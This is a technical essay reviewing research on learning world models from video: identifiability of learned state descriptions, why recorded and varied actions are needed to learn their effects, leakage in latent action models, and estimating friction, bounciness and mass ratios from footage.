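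The arm, camera and training method were the same in both conditions, so the loss came from how the arm behaved. Several assumptions failed at once in the second condition, including the bell curve and the equal predictability of the two joints, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Still, most video shows people and machines acting with a purpose. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data with something close to a random walk. This is practical for a robot at play, but such data is rare on the internet.

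The theory also requires that different states never produce the same observation. A single photograph of a sliding box does not meet this requirement because it does not show the box's speed, though a short clip could. If nobody touches the boxes, even a long clip cannot distinguish a heavy box from a light one that looks identical.

### The rotation that remains

The leftover rotation Q is a problem for some uses of the description but not others. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left while a nearby knife stays put. Suppose c and k are the positions of the cup and the knife. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the description holds (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2 instead. Both positions can still be recovered from these two numbers, but changing either number alone moves both objects.

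Rotation does not affect a planner that scores each candidate by its distance from the goal, because rotation preserves distances. A constraint on the knife alone is harder to apply, because someone must first find which combination of numbers represents the knife's position. A modest set of examples with labelled knife positions would be enough to find it, because the relation is linear.

Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation without labels. They call the set of observed variables that a latent variable affects its footprint. Their method picks the rotation that makes these dependencies as sparse as possible. They prove that this recovers the individual latent variables, up to order and sign, if no two have the same footprint and dependencies do not cancel by coincidence. Whether video meets the first condition depends on what counts as an observed variable. A footprint includes everything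 that a latent variable can ever affect. If the cup and the knife can both go anywhere on the table, each can affect any pixel, and their pixel footprints may be identical.

In their final theorem, Klindt and colleagues prove that if h(z) = Qz and the cost of a plan does not change under rotation, then the best plan in the learned description is also the best plan in the real world, at the same cost. This does not show that passive video is enough for planning, because the theorem takes as given p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_t), the probability of each next state under each action, and expresses it in the learned coordinates. Training on pairs of frames supplies only how the state changes on average under whatever was happening in the film. Klindt and colleagues state that the action-conditioned transition "must still be learned".

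Their planning experiment has the same limit. They drew a straight line from the description of a start frame to that of a goal frame, then looked up the real frames closest to points along it. Across 30 start-goal pairs, the arm's path was statistically indistinguishable from the ideal when the encoder had trained on Gaussian pairs, and longer than the ideal when the encoder had trained on purposeful movement. This is good evidence about the quality of the map, but the experiment involves no learned model of what a motor command does.

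### Two machines with the same film

A small example shows why a perfect map is not enough. A box rides on a cart along a rail, and a person with a lever tries to keep it at a mark. Let z be the cart's distance from the mark and u the position of the lever. The cart follows

z′ = Az + Bu + noise,

where A describes what the cart does by itself and B the effect of the lever. In the first machine A = 1 and B = 1, so the cart stays where it is unless the lever moves it. In the second A = 0.5 and B = 0. The lever is unplugged, and a spring pulls the cart halfway back to the mark at every step.

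The person always sets u = −0.5z. The first machine then gives z′ = z − 0.5z + noise = 0.5z + noise, which is also what the second gives. If the noise is the same, the films are identical. But if a robot takes over and sets u = 1 when the cart is at the mark, the cart moves to 1 on average in the first machine and stays at 0 on average in the second.

Unlike the boxes of unknown weight, this example has no hidden common cause, because the camera shows the cart and the lever at all times. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.75, both machines satisfy the LeJEPA theorem exactly, with ρ = 0.5, so an encoder trained on either film would recover z. Recording every lever position would not help either, because it is always −0.5z and adds no information beyond z. The film determines only that A − 0.5B = 0.5, which many pairs of A and B satisfy.

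The person can fix this by moving the lever a little at random. Suppose u = −0.5z + 0.1η, with η fresh noise of variance 1. These small movements affect the cart's next position only in the first machine. But the learner has to know when the lever moved. If the lever is out of shot and nobody recorded its random movements, they look like extra noise. The first machine with noise variance 0.74 would then produce the same film of the cart as the second with noise variance 0.75.

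### Two margins for a controlled world

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general theory. The next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where the state z and action a can have many dimensions, A and B are matrices, and everything is Gaussian. The learner receives the recorded actions and images of the state taken through an unknown invertible camera. It trains an encoder together with a predictor of the next description, and the descriptions must again follow a standard Gaussian. Whether this works depends on two numbers, and both depend on the behavior policy, the rule used to choose the actions in the data.

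The first number, the representation margin, determines whether the encoder recovers the state. Zhang and colleagues take the part of the next state that the present state and action predict, Az + Ba, and compute its variance in every direction. The margin is the smallest of these variances minus the square of the largest. The largest is squared because a quadratic distortion of the most predictable direction can be predictable to that degree. With variances of 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, so both true directions are more predictable than the distortion. With 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is −0.06. A distortion of the first variable could then be more predictable than the second variable, so an encoder might learn the first one twice and miss the other. Klindt and colleagues did not need this condition, because in their world all variables are equally predictable and the margin,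 ρ² − ρ⁴, is always positive.

The second number, the action margin, is the variance left in the action once the state is known, measured in the direction where the action varies least. It is zero for the person who always sets u = −0.5z, and 0.1² = 0.01 with the small random movements.

Zhang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if both margins are positive, perfect training recovers the state up to a rotation Q, and the predictor computes the correct average result, Q(Az + Ba), for every state and action. This holds even for very large actions, because Gaussian variation gives every range of actions some probability in every state, and the theorem assumes unlimited data and a predictor without sudden jumps. A finite recording will contain no very large actions, and the theorem does not guarantee that a model trained on it will predict their results correctly.

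The third theorem shows that a positive but small margin gives little reassurance. In the first machine, with the small random lever movements present in the data, a model that wrongly treats the lever as unplugged predicts 0.5z where the correct prediction is 0.5z + 0.1η. This adds 0.01 to the average squared error of 0.74 that the noise makes unavoidable, so anyone checking the model's forecasts against the film would see an increase of just over 1%. If the lever's random movements grow to variance 1, the extra error becomes 1, or 100 times larger. In general, for random action noise of size σ, the theorem constructs a predictor whose error on the wider range of actions is 1/σ² times its excess error on the training data.

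A model can reach the factor of 100, but another with the same training error might make its mistakes elsewhere and do well on new actions. The theorem sets no upper limit on the error on new actions. More data helps as long as σ is above zero, but if σ = 0, no amount is enough to estimate B. By the usual formula for a regression slope, the number of recorded steps needed to estimate B to a given accuracy is proportional to 1/σ². With σ = 0.1 and noise of variance 0.74, it takes about 7,400 steps to reduce the standard error of B to 0.1.

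Skilled behaviour is therefore poor training data for learning the effects of actions. If an expert always responds to a given situation in the one best way, the data doesn't show what the alternatives would have done. Data from a clumsy beginner is more useful for this because the beginner responds to similar situations in many different ways.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with two-dimensional states and actions and four nonlinear "cameras", training on 100,000 steps each time. With no random variation in the actions, the models predicted well for actions like those in the data and badly for others, and the estimates of A and B were both wrong. More variation improved both. The errors also affected planning. Each planner chose among the same 210 action sequences to reach 180 reachable goals, and the average miss fell sharply as variation increased, almost to zero at the highest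 levels. The representation margin was a conservative criterion, since recovery worsened gradually as the margin fell through zero.

These conditions were easy because the dynamics were linear, the noise was Gaussian, the state was fully visible, and each "image" was just a pair of numbers. The positive results may not carry over to real scenes such as kitchens, but the negative ones should. If a learner cannot tell two linear systems apart, allowing for nonlinear systems as well will not make the task easier.

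### Telling individual causes apart

The idea of using actions to find the variables of a scene comes from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) showed that interventions change the geometry of the set of values that variables can take together. If a cup always sits on its saucer, the range of places where the cup can be depends on where the saucer is. If someone sets the cup's position from outside, that dependence disappears. They proved that data from such interventions is enough to recover the latent variables up to order and scale, without assumptions about how the variables are distributed or depend on one another. For linear systems, according to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues proved that one perfect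 intervention per latent variable is enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) comes closer to passive video. It aimed to learn causal structure by watching someone else interact with a system, using pairs of images taken before and after an unknown intervention. Its first experiments recovered causal variables and their graph from pixels. But the method assumes that every variable is intervened on and that each intervention is perfect, meaning it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. The second assumption fails when a person feels a box's weight before deciding whether to push it, because the push then depends on the weight.

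*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) applies this approach to JEPAs with recorded actions. Its theorem removes the rotation, so each causal variable can be recovered separately, up to the variables' order and a distortion of each one on its own. The theorem does not assume a bell curve or linear dynamics. Its main condition is the one from Hyvärinen and colleagues, with the action in place of u. For d latent variables, there must be at least 2d + 1 actions that change how the variables evolve in sufficiently different ways, so a box with two coordinates would need five.

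Five different pushes are not enough, however. In the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues use in practice, the condition can hold only if actions change both the average result and its uncertainty. If every push has the same random scatter and only the average distance differs, half the rows of the matrix in the condition are zero and the theorem does not apply. The theorem therefore does not cover the cart on its rail or any of Zhang and colleagues' systems. In real life, a hard shove probably does have a less certain outcome than a gentle one, so the condition is less strange than it looks, but the number of actions alone does not show whether it holds.

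In simulations, the average match between learned and true variables (1 is perfect) rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell when actions changed only the average or only the uncertainty. Removing parts of the observation, so that the state was no longer fully visible, lowered the match from 0.96 to 0.53.

In one visual environment, the representation learned by an existing model, PLDM, contained almost all the information about the true state, but in a scrambled form that was hard to use. A network could decode the true state from this representation with an R² of 0.989, yet the match between its individual components and the true variables was only 0.485.

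Liu and colleagues also trained their model on video and actions from three kinds of robot arm and tested it on two others. After 20 predicted steps, its R² was still above 0.90 on both new arms, while the baselines' scores fell much further. This is encouraging, but each model is scored against its own descriptions of the later frames, and a description that leaves out difficult details is easier to predict. These recordings also have no true causal variables to check the descriptions against.

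### Measuring the effect of an action directly

*Do-JEPA* uses pairs of simulated runs that differ only in the action, which show exactly what the action changed. One test used four objects in a ring, each affecting the next, and three irrelevant variables that changed in step with the action during training. A model that had to select the one variable the action affected directly selected an irrelevant one in every test case. When training also used the paired runs to show which object responded first, the model selected the correct object 99.95% of the time. The model with the lowest prediction error in this comparison did not represent where the action took effect, so ranking the models by prediction error would not have revealed this problem.

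The order in which objects responded also showed how an effect spreads. Models trained on that order scored 0.975 at identifying which objects affect which, compared with 0.624 without it (0.5 is chance). This worked only when the frames were close enough together in time. If A moves B and B moves C between two frames, the result looks the same as if A had moved both. In a second system, as more of these steps fell between frames, accuracy at finding direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 (1 is perfect), while prediction error barely changed. Fast collisions cause the same problem in ordinary video.

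The last tests used images of a simulated robot finger pushing a block. When the block's mass and friction changed, training on paired differences reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% compared with training on the same runs separately. Irrelevant changes in the picture also altered the predicted effects 66% less. In models trained from scratch, however, paired training raised ordinary prediction error by more than 50% under the changed conditions. Better effect prediction did not lead to better control in the one planning study, which added paired training to an existing planner for a simulated pushing task. The planner's success rate over 600 attempts stayed within three percentage points of the original.

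## Can actions be inferred from video that records none?

The theorems showing that the effects of actions can be recovered assume a record of those actions, and internet video has none. But video often shows what someone did. If a hand rests against the left side of a box, and the box is 2 cm further right in the next frame, the person probably pushed it. Latent action models are trained to make this kind of inference for each pair of consecutive frames.

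### How a latent action model works

Training involves two networks. An inverse model compresses two successive frames into a short code. A forward model tries to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one. The first frame already shows the table, the hand and the box, so the code is most useful if it carries whatever changed. The code has to be short because a long one could carry the whole second frame, and the forward model could just copy it.

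Once trained, the forward model can serve as a world model that takes codes in place of actions. Engineers can also run the inverse model over a whole video collection and train another network to predict the next code from the current frame, so that it imitates the people in the videos. Both uses still need some recorded actions to connect the codes to motor commands, though researchers hope a few examples will be enough.

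In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to work from 2019 that had limited success on simple problems. LAPO (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) reduced the method to the two networks above and did well on a hard set of video games. Genie (Bruce and colleagues, 2024) used discrete codes learned from game video to control a video world model. In game video, the player's actions explain most of what changes between frames. Nikulin and colleagues point out that this isn't true of ordinary video, where people walk past in the background and cameras shake.

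### The largest change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced both networks with linear maps so that they could solve the training problem exactly. Each frame is a list of numbers, o, and the next frame is

o′ = o + q + e,

where q is the change that the agent's action caused and e is exogenous change, meaning everything else that moved. The inverse model computes a code c = Ro + So′, and the forward model predicts Mo + Nc, where R, S, M and N are matrices to be learned. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives the prediction error

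(M + NR + NS − I)o + (NS − I)(q + e),

where I is the identity matrix. If the changes are uncorrelated with the scene o, the average squared error is the sum of one part from each term. Setting M = I − NR − NS removes the first part and leaves

E‖(NS − I)(q + e)‖².

The matrix NS turns a change into a code and back. A code of k numbers can preserve at most k directions of change, so training selects the k directions with the most variance. This is principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. The formula contains only the sum q + e, so it gives no extra weight to the changes the agent caused.

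Suppose only two things move in a film: a box that someone pushes left or right, and a curtain blowing behind it. Their movements are independent, with variance 1 for the box and 4 for the curtain, and the code is a single number. The forward model's average squared error is 4 if the code records the box, because the model misses the curtain, but only 1 if the code records the curtain. For a mixture in which a share s of the code's variance comes from the box, the error is 1 + 3s. The best code therefore records only the curtain and contains no information about the pushes. Labelled examples collected afterwards can't help, because a code independent of the pushes can't be translated into them.

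Variance here depends on how much of the picture changes, regardless of how much the change matters. A shaking camera alters every pixel, so it can easily produce more variance than a moving hand.

Zhang and colleagues simulated larger cases, with 128 numbers per frame and eight-dimensional actions. The code captured the controllable change first when the background change had half its standard deviation, but captured the background first when the background had twice the standard deviation, as the curtain does. In that second case, no code length kept the background out. Random noise spread evenly over the frame did little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most.

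A code of two numbers would describe the motion of both the box and the curtain, and a few labelled pushes could then identify which part of the code describes the box. In real video, though, so many things move that a code long enough to describe them all could also encode much of the next frame.

### Habits drop out of the code

The derivation assumed that changes are uncorrelated with the scene, which is false when people act with a purpose. If someone always responds to a situation in the same way, the forward model can predict the response from the first frame, so the code does not need to include it. Zhang and colleagues split each action into a part determined by the scene and a random part, and showed that the forward model can account for the effect of the scene-determined part, so that the code contains only the random part.

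In the earlier example of the cart on a rail, the operator always sets the lever to minus half the cart's distance from the mark. A forward model trained on this video learns that the cart moves halfway back at each step, so the code contains nothing about the lever. If the operator also makes small random movements, the code can capture only those. A code of zero then represents the operator's usual lever position at that point on the rail, which is different for every cart position.

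In the simulations, the code held less information about the action as the behaviour became more predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend adding exploratory recordings to expert demonstrations. Even when actions are recorded, they need random variation before their effects can be identified. This requirement is harder to meet without a record, because the operator's small movements share the code's limited space with every other change that the first frame doesn't predict.

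### What leaks from the second frame

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the world as two separate states, one that actions affect and an exogenous one that changes by itself. The second frame depends on the new exogenous state, and the code is the forward model's only source of information about that new state.

Lee and colleagues prove that the best linear model always leaks, meaning that its code depends on the new exogenous state. Suppose the best model's code did not. Its prediction would not change with the background, so it would miss all the variation that the background caused. Keeping the forward model but replacing the inverse model with one that reads from the second frame exactly the part of the change that a code can express would reduce the error in that part to zero and leave the rest of the error unchanged. The new model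 would be better, which contradicts the assumption that the original was best. The proof requires exogenous change to have some variance in every direction, which Lee and colleagues consider natural for large, varied video collections. The training objective therefore rewards leakage, and training for longer will not remove it.

They also tested LAPA, a latent action model made for robots, on real recordings of a robot arm and on edited copies in which a different robot body makes the same movements. The inverse model received a first frame showing the original robot and a second frame showing the substitute. The forward model then received the same first frame and the code the inverse model had produced. If the code had held only the movement, the output would have shown the original robot in its new position, but it resembled the substitute.

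The team measured the match between images in decibels, where a loss of 10 dB means ten times the mean squared error. The swapped prediction matched the original robot's next frame 7.3 dB worse than ordinary reconstruction of the original footage did, which is more than five times the error. It matched the substitute's next frame only 1.9 dB worse than ordinary reconstruction of the edited footage did. Ordinary reconstruction was only 1.4 dB worse on the edited footage than on the original, so unfamiliar images can't explain the 7.3 dB drop.

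No real robot changes its body between two frames, so this test shows what information the code can carry but doesn't measure how much of the code appearance takes up in normal use. The test also left the background unchanged.

Lee and colleagues also compared remedies by training the same kind of model from scratch. They measured how well a linear map could recover the gripper's movement through space from the code, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.42 with the standard method. It fell to 0.36 when the model also had to use a code from one version of a scene to rebuild the other version, which makes appearance useless as a clue. It was 0.32 with a frozen image encoder that responds less to irrelevant changes, and 0.12 when the code also had to predict recorded actions. All three remedies stopped the model from reproducing the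 substitute robot in the swap test. But for every model, the linear map did no better than guessing the average at recovering the gripper's rotation or its opening and closing, and a robot needs both to pick anything up.

### How far a few labels go

The box-and-curtain example shows why recorded actions help so much during training. If training adds a penalty, with weight w, for failing to predict the push from the code, a code that records the curtain has a loss of 1 + w, while one that records the box still has a loss of 4. Recording the box is therefore better once w exceeds 3. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labeling 1% of the data was enough to overcome strong background change. Their proof covers only the limit in which the labels outweigh everything else.

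Nikulin and colleagues ran a more realistic test with four simulated bodies, from a running cheetah to a walking humanoid. They added moving video backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. Each body had 5,000 recorded runs, and they revealed the actions for at most 128 of them, about 2.5%. They scored each method against a network trained to imitate the same runs with every action visible.

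LAPO did worse under these conditions than imitating the few labelled runs and ignoring the rest of the video. Nikulin and colleagues then improved it by letting the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, predicting features instead of pixels, randomly shifting and rotating the images, and lengthening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A linear map could then recover the true actions from the codes about eight times more accurately. Control performance only doubled, however, and was barely better than imitating the labelled runs alone. The longer code contains the action but also a great deal about the background, and the imitating network had to learn to predict all of it.

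The largest gain came from using the same 128 labelled runs to train the codes, instead of only to translate them afterwards. Performance rose about fourfold, to 0.44 of the fully labelled score. Training with labels also allowed much shorter codes. Cutting them from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with labels in training and by 63% without. This challenges the usual plan of learning codes from video first and turning to real actions later.

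Nikulin and colleagues found that labels did not make the codes transfer between bodies. They trained on video of three bodies and used labelled runs from a fourth, but did no better than imitating those labelled runs from scratch. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to teach a robot arm from video of human hands, although the four bodies differ greatly in shape and the experiment was small by current standards.

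A theorem from Misra and colleagues (2024) may help explain the poor results without labels. As Nikulin and colleagues describe it, the theorem concerns learning a minimal description of a scene, one that contains exactly what an agent needs for control. When the background has its own patterns over time, learning this description from video can require exponentially more data than learning it from recordings with actions. A record of pushes distinguishes the box from the curtain, because only the box's movements follow the pushes. Without that record, a smoothly swaying curtain can look just as controlled as the box.

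The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but it does not show that every kitchen video is one. It also covers only descriptions of states. Misra and colleagues suggested that the same would hold for latent actions but did not analyse it.

### Codes learned from internet video

The best evidence for latent actions comes from *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026). They trained on a large set of YouTube videos, with V-JEPA 2 as a frozen encoder. Their forward model uses latent action codes of 128 numbers to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame rather than its pixels. They compared three ways to limit what the codes could carry, which were adding noise, pushing most of the numbers towards zero, and restricting codes to a fixed list. The fixed list, which many earlier systems used, did not capture the variety of real video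 well. When a man walked into a room, it produced something like a blob, while the other two methods produced a walking man.

Some codes carried over to quite different scenes. When codes from a video of a man moving left were applied to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. Because people, animals and cars have different bodies, the codes came to describe changes at particular places in the camera's view. In a scene with two people, a code for walking moved only the person standing where the walker had been in the original video.

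Garrido and colleagues found little leakage when they joined two unrelated videos and measured the prediction error at the cut. If the codes could carry a whole frame, the error would not have risen there, but it at least doubled for every type of code. This is compatible with the robot-swapping result, because a code may be too small for an entire unfamiliar scene and still have room for the appearance of a robot arm. Consistent with this, they saw traces of the new scene after the cut. The frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder probably also helped limit leakage, since a frozen encoder was one of the remedies that worked for Lee and colleagues.

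To control the model, the team trained a small network, called a controller, that turns a known robot action into a code. The controller also needs the preceding frame, because the code for an action depends on the camera's position. Moving the gripper 5 cm forward shifts it to the right in one camera's view and makes it look larger in another's. Without the preceding frame, the controller learned to output codes that left the arm still.

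The planner then searched for sequences of three actions that would move a robot arm to a position shown in an image, much as the V-JEPA 2-AC planner does. The best version missed by 10 cm on average over 64 trials, compared with 15 cm for V-JEPA 2-AC and 5 cm for the best comparison model trained with recorded actions. Results depended heavily on how tightly training had limited the codes, and the worst version missed by 49 cm. Including unlabelled robot video from Droid in the training reduced the best error to 6 cm. On a navigation task, the planner beat a method that chooses movements without a world model, but not a world model trained with actions.

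The 10 cm result is a real achievement because its forward model learned only from YouTube. But no robot carried out the plans. The experimenters scored each plan by comparing its total movement with the movement in a recording. They also trained the controller on Droid's recorded actions without testing how few would have been enough. The tasks involved moving an arm through free space, where a command and the resulting change are nearly the same.

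### Giving codes the same meaning everywhere

A code that works in one scene may mean something else in another. *Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ordinary training allows this. If we take any trained model and reverse the sign of every code in kitchens but not in warehouses, the forward model can recognise a kitchen from the first frame and reverse the sign back, so its predictions and training error stay the same. A code that moves things right in the warehouse now moves them left in the kitchen. The same argument works for any reversible relabelling of the codes, and each type of scene can have a different one.

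Jiang and colleagues add a reference shared by all the scenes, based on how a frozen video encoder's description of a clip changes from one frame to the next. Training pushes the clip's average code to match the direction of that change. They tested the codes on game footage with eight movement and camera controls. They trained a simple classifier to identify the control from codes in first-person video, then tested it on third-person video. It scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 with an earlier method, AdaWorld.

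With better codes, the model needed fewer labels to be controlled. After about one minute of labelled first-person video, its error in camera rotation was 0.47, compared with 0.64 for AdaWorld and 1.28 for a video generator that received the actions directly. After two hours, the errors were 0.38, 0.38 and 0.45, respectively, so pretraining on latent actions helped most when labels were scarce. All three models had the same small number of adjustable parameters at this stage, and Jiang and colleagues expect a larger number to narrow the remaining gap.

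*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) penalizes leakage. During training, a second pathway predicts the next frame from the code alone. It can succeed only if the code carries information about what the next frame looks like, so training adjusts the inverse model to make this pathway fail. The normal pathway, which receives both the first frame and the code, must still succeed.

In a simulated pushing task, this penalty raised planning success from 17% to 64%, about the same as AdaWorld's published result. CLAW had the highest success rate on four of the six tasks in that benchmark, but it succeeded only 12% of the time on one button-pressing task, compared with 29% for AdaWorld. The version without the penalty had lower leakage scores in three of four game environments because its forward model made little use of the code. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the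 code also affects the predictions.

### A change that happened and a change the agent can make

Even a perfect code describes what changed between two frames, which may differ from what anyone tried to do. In one game Ayalew and colleagues used, the picture barely changes when a player tries to walk into a wall, and the inverse model gives this transition nearly the same code as standing still. They say their method's main limitation is that it learns "what transitions look like rather than which ones are permitted", and think that fixing this probably requires interaction.

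When CLAW's planner searches over codes, it replaces each candidate with the nearest code that the inverse model has produced from real footage. This excludes codes that don't correspond to any observed change, but a change that was possible in one scene may be impossible in another. Jiang and colleagues found that when a transferred movement would have caused a collision, their model sometimes altered or removed the obstacle so that the movement could continue. A planner using such a model could choose a route through a wall because the predicted result would show no collision.

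The same thing can happen without any visual glitch. The two carts described earlier produced identical film, although one responded to its lever and the other's lever was unplugged. A latent action model trained on either film, with the lever out of shot, would learn the same codes and the same forward model. One code would stand for "the cart jumps a centimetre to the right", and the model would predict that jump correctly. But in the cart with the unplugged lever, random jolts cause these jumps, and no lever position can produce them.

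Labelled examples reveal this difference, because the recorded lever movements would have no relation to the codes, but they don't reveal hidden causes as easily. When a robot pushes closed boxes that look alike but have two different weights, the inverse model is given the outcomes and assigns one code to sliding and another to staying. A controller like that of Garrido and colleagues receives only the command and the frame before the push, so it can't tell which boxes will slide. If it is trained to reduce squared error, its best output is the average of the two codes, and the world model might then predict a short slide that no box ever made.

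## Which physical properties can be read off a video?

A video shows where each moving object appears in each frame. If a physical law connects that motion to a property such as friction, we can often infer the property from the motion, without any record of who pushed what. But the object must have moved in a way that depends on the property. A ball sitting still on a table gives no clue to how well it bounces. The calculation may also need a unit of length or mass, which video alone doesn't provide.

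### Scale from a single camera

A camera places a point that is X metres to the side and Z metres away at picture position fX/Z, where f is a constant of the lens. If X and Z both double, the position stays the same, so a box 40 cm wide at 2 m looks the same as a box 80 cm wide at 4 m. If the whole scene doubles in size, including every distance that anything travels, the video doesn't change. With enough viewpoints, one moving camera can therefore recover the shape of every surface it sees, but not true sizes or speeds.

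*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for measuring motion in video, describes the gap between pixel and real-world measurements as a single unknown number. When objects keep a constant distance from a fixed camera, multiplying any size, speed or acceleration in pixels by the same factor gives its real value. One known real size, speed or acceleration is enough to calculate that factor. If a box 200 pixels wide measures 40 cm, each pixel represents 2 mm, and a box moving at 500 pixels per second is moving at 1 m/s. Measuring motion towards or away from the camera also requires distances from the camera, which the benchmark supplies.

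Gravity can take the place of a ruler. A dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 m/s², so if its acceleration in the video is 4,900 pixels per second squared, each pixel is again 2 mm. This works only if the playback speed is known. Slowing the video to quarter speed divides every acceleration by 16, and a viewer who didn't notice would calculate that everything in the scene was 16 times its true size.

### Friction, bouncing and swinging

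A block starts across a level table at 2 m/s and slides 1 m before it stops. The friction force on it is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by m gives a deceleration of μg, which stops a block with starting speed v after a distance d = v²/(2μg). Therefore

μ = v²/(2gd) = 2²/(2 × 9.8 × 1) ≈ 0.2.

Mass dropped out when we divided by m, so we can't infer it from the slide. A 100 g block and a 10 kg block with the same coefficient would stop in the same place. The estimate of μ does depend on the scale of the scene. If the scene were ten times smaller, the block would have started at 0.2 m/s and stopped after 10 cm, and μ would be 0.02. The result also applies only to this block on this table, so a different tabletop would need its own clip. Errors in μ are a serious problem for a robot, since *PIN-WM*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues,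 describes pushing and poking as highly sensitive to friction and bounciness.

Bounciness can be measured from a video without knowing the scene's scale, because it is a ratio. Its standard measure, the coefficient of restitution, is the speed just after an impact divided by the speed just before it. For a dropped ball, *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) computes it as the square root of the ratio of bounce height to drop height. A ball that returns to 64% of its starting height has a coefficient of 0.8, whatever that height is.

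For things that swing or vibrate, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, prove how much film is enough. They assume that one changing quantity z produces the pictures and follows the law

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0,

where γ₁ describes the damping and γ₀ sets the frequency. An encoder turns each frame into a number, f(z), which may be a distorted version of the true position. If a law of the same form, with coefficients η₁ and η₀, fits the encoder's numbers, then substituting one law into the other gives

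f″(z)v² + (η₁ − γ₁)f′(z)v + η₀f(z) − γ₀zf′(z) = 0,

where v is the velocity. At any one position, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero. If the object passes through each position in some range at three different velocities, all the coefficients must be zero there. It follows that f only shifts and rescales the position, and that η₁ and η₀ are the true values.

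A pendulum that gradually loses speed meets this condition within two full swings. A door with a strong closer, which returns to its frame without overshooting, passes each position at most twice, so meeting the condition takes three clips with different starts. Using real clips with a still camera and a plain background, Wang and colleagues estimated pendulum lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 m for pendulums whose true lengths were 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 m. They needed no ruler because a pendulum's frequency depends on its length and on gravity. For a weight on a spring, the same two coefficients are the damping and the stiffness, each divided by the mass, so again the mass can't be determined separately.

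### Collisions give a ratio of masses

A block moving at 2 m/s hits a block at rest. The first slows to 0.5 m/s and the second moves off at 1 m/s. Momentum is the same before and after, so

m₁ × 2 = m₁ × 0.5 + m₂ × 1,

and m₂/m₁ = 1.5. Measuring the speeds in pixels per second would give the same ratio. The clip also fixes the restitution for this pair of blocks, which is the speed at which they separate divided by the speed at which they met, or 0.5/2 = 0.25.

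If both masses are multiplied by ten, the equation still holds at the same speeds. If the coefficient of friction is also the same, both blocks slide to rest in the same places and the video is identical. A robot pushing the blocks would detect the difference, because at a coefficient of 0.2 it takes about 2 newtons to keep a 1 kg block sliding and about 20 newtons for a 10 kg block.

Likewise, if every mass and force in a scene were ten times larger, every acceleration would stay the same, and so would the video. Finding masses in kilograms therefore requires a known force or mass, such as a reading on a kitchen scale in the shot. One such value is enough to find the mass of every object linked by filmed collisions. For example, if the first block weighs 2 kg, the second, which is 1.5 times as heavy, weighs 3 kg.

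The 2019 survey *Estimation and Exploitation of Objects' Inertial Parameters in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation* describes a similar result for objects of known shape that stick or slide on a rigid surface. Tracking such an object's motion gives both its mass and its rotational inertia (its resistance to being spun) if the contact forces are known, but only the ratio of the two if the forces are unknown.

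### What is inside a closed box

The motion of a closed box tumbling through the air can reveal its centre of mass, because a freely flying object rotates about that point. Goria (2026) tested this in simulation in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*. After eight throws, the error in the centre of mass fell to 1% of the initial uncertainty, and the error in the ratios of rotational inertia about different axes fell to 0.6%. The error in absolute mass was still 74% of the initial uncertainty.

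Goria then made four boxes with identical surfaces, each with a dense ball hidden in a different place inside. After three throws, the system picked the right box in 79% of 144 trials, compared with 25% by chance, and in 65% when the hidden ball was lighter. A version of the system that wasn't told the boxes differed also detected the difference from their motion. The same method failed to distinguish variants of ordinary household shapes, and in the main tests the simulator supplied tracking data that would otherwise have to come from camera footage.

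Without air, a box evenly packed with books could tumble exactly like one evenly packed with crumpled paper. In air, the lighter box slows down more. Goria's system recovered the ratio of drag to mass for a falling sphere to within 4% on average, and for an object of known size and shape, drag could in principle provide the known force needed to determine its mass. However, the effect would be very small for a heavy box on a short flight, and people rarely throw the boxes whose contents matter most.

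### Liquids, and how well networks read motion

A thick liquid spreads slowly when it lands, but a thin one may too if it arrives in a narrow trickle. Zhan and colleagues therefore filmed liquids poured through a funnel with a fixed nozzle from a fixed height, which kept the stream's width and landing speed the same. Under those conditions, the rate at which the puddle grows indicates the viscosity. Ordinary videos of pouring usually lack these controls.

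They compared direct measurement with features from large video models. The direct method tracked the height of a ball, the area of a puddle or the path of a sliding block. For the video models, they kept the features fixed and trained a small network on simulated clips to estimate each property from those features. The table shows the correlation between the estimates and the true values on 100 real clips per property, where 1 is perfect.

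| Property | Direct measurement | V-JEPA 2 features | Features from DynamiCrafter, a video generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounciness | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Viscosity | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Friction | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

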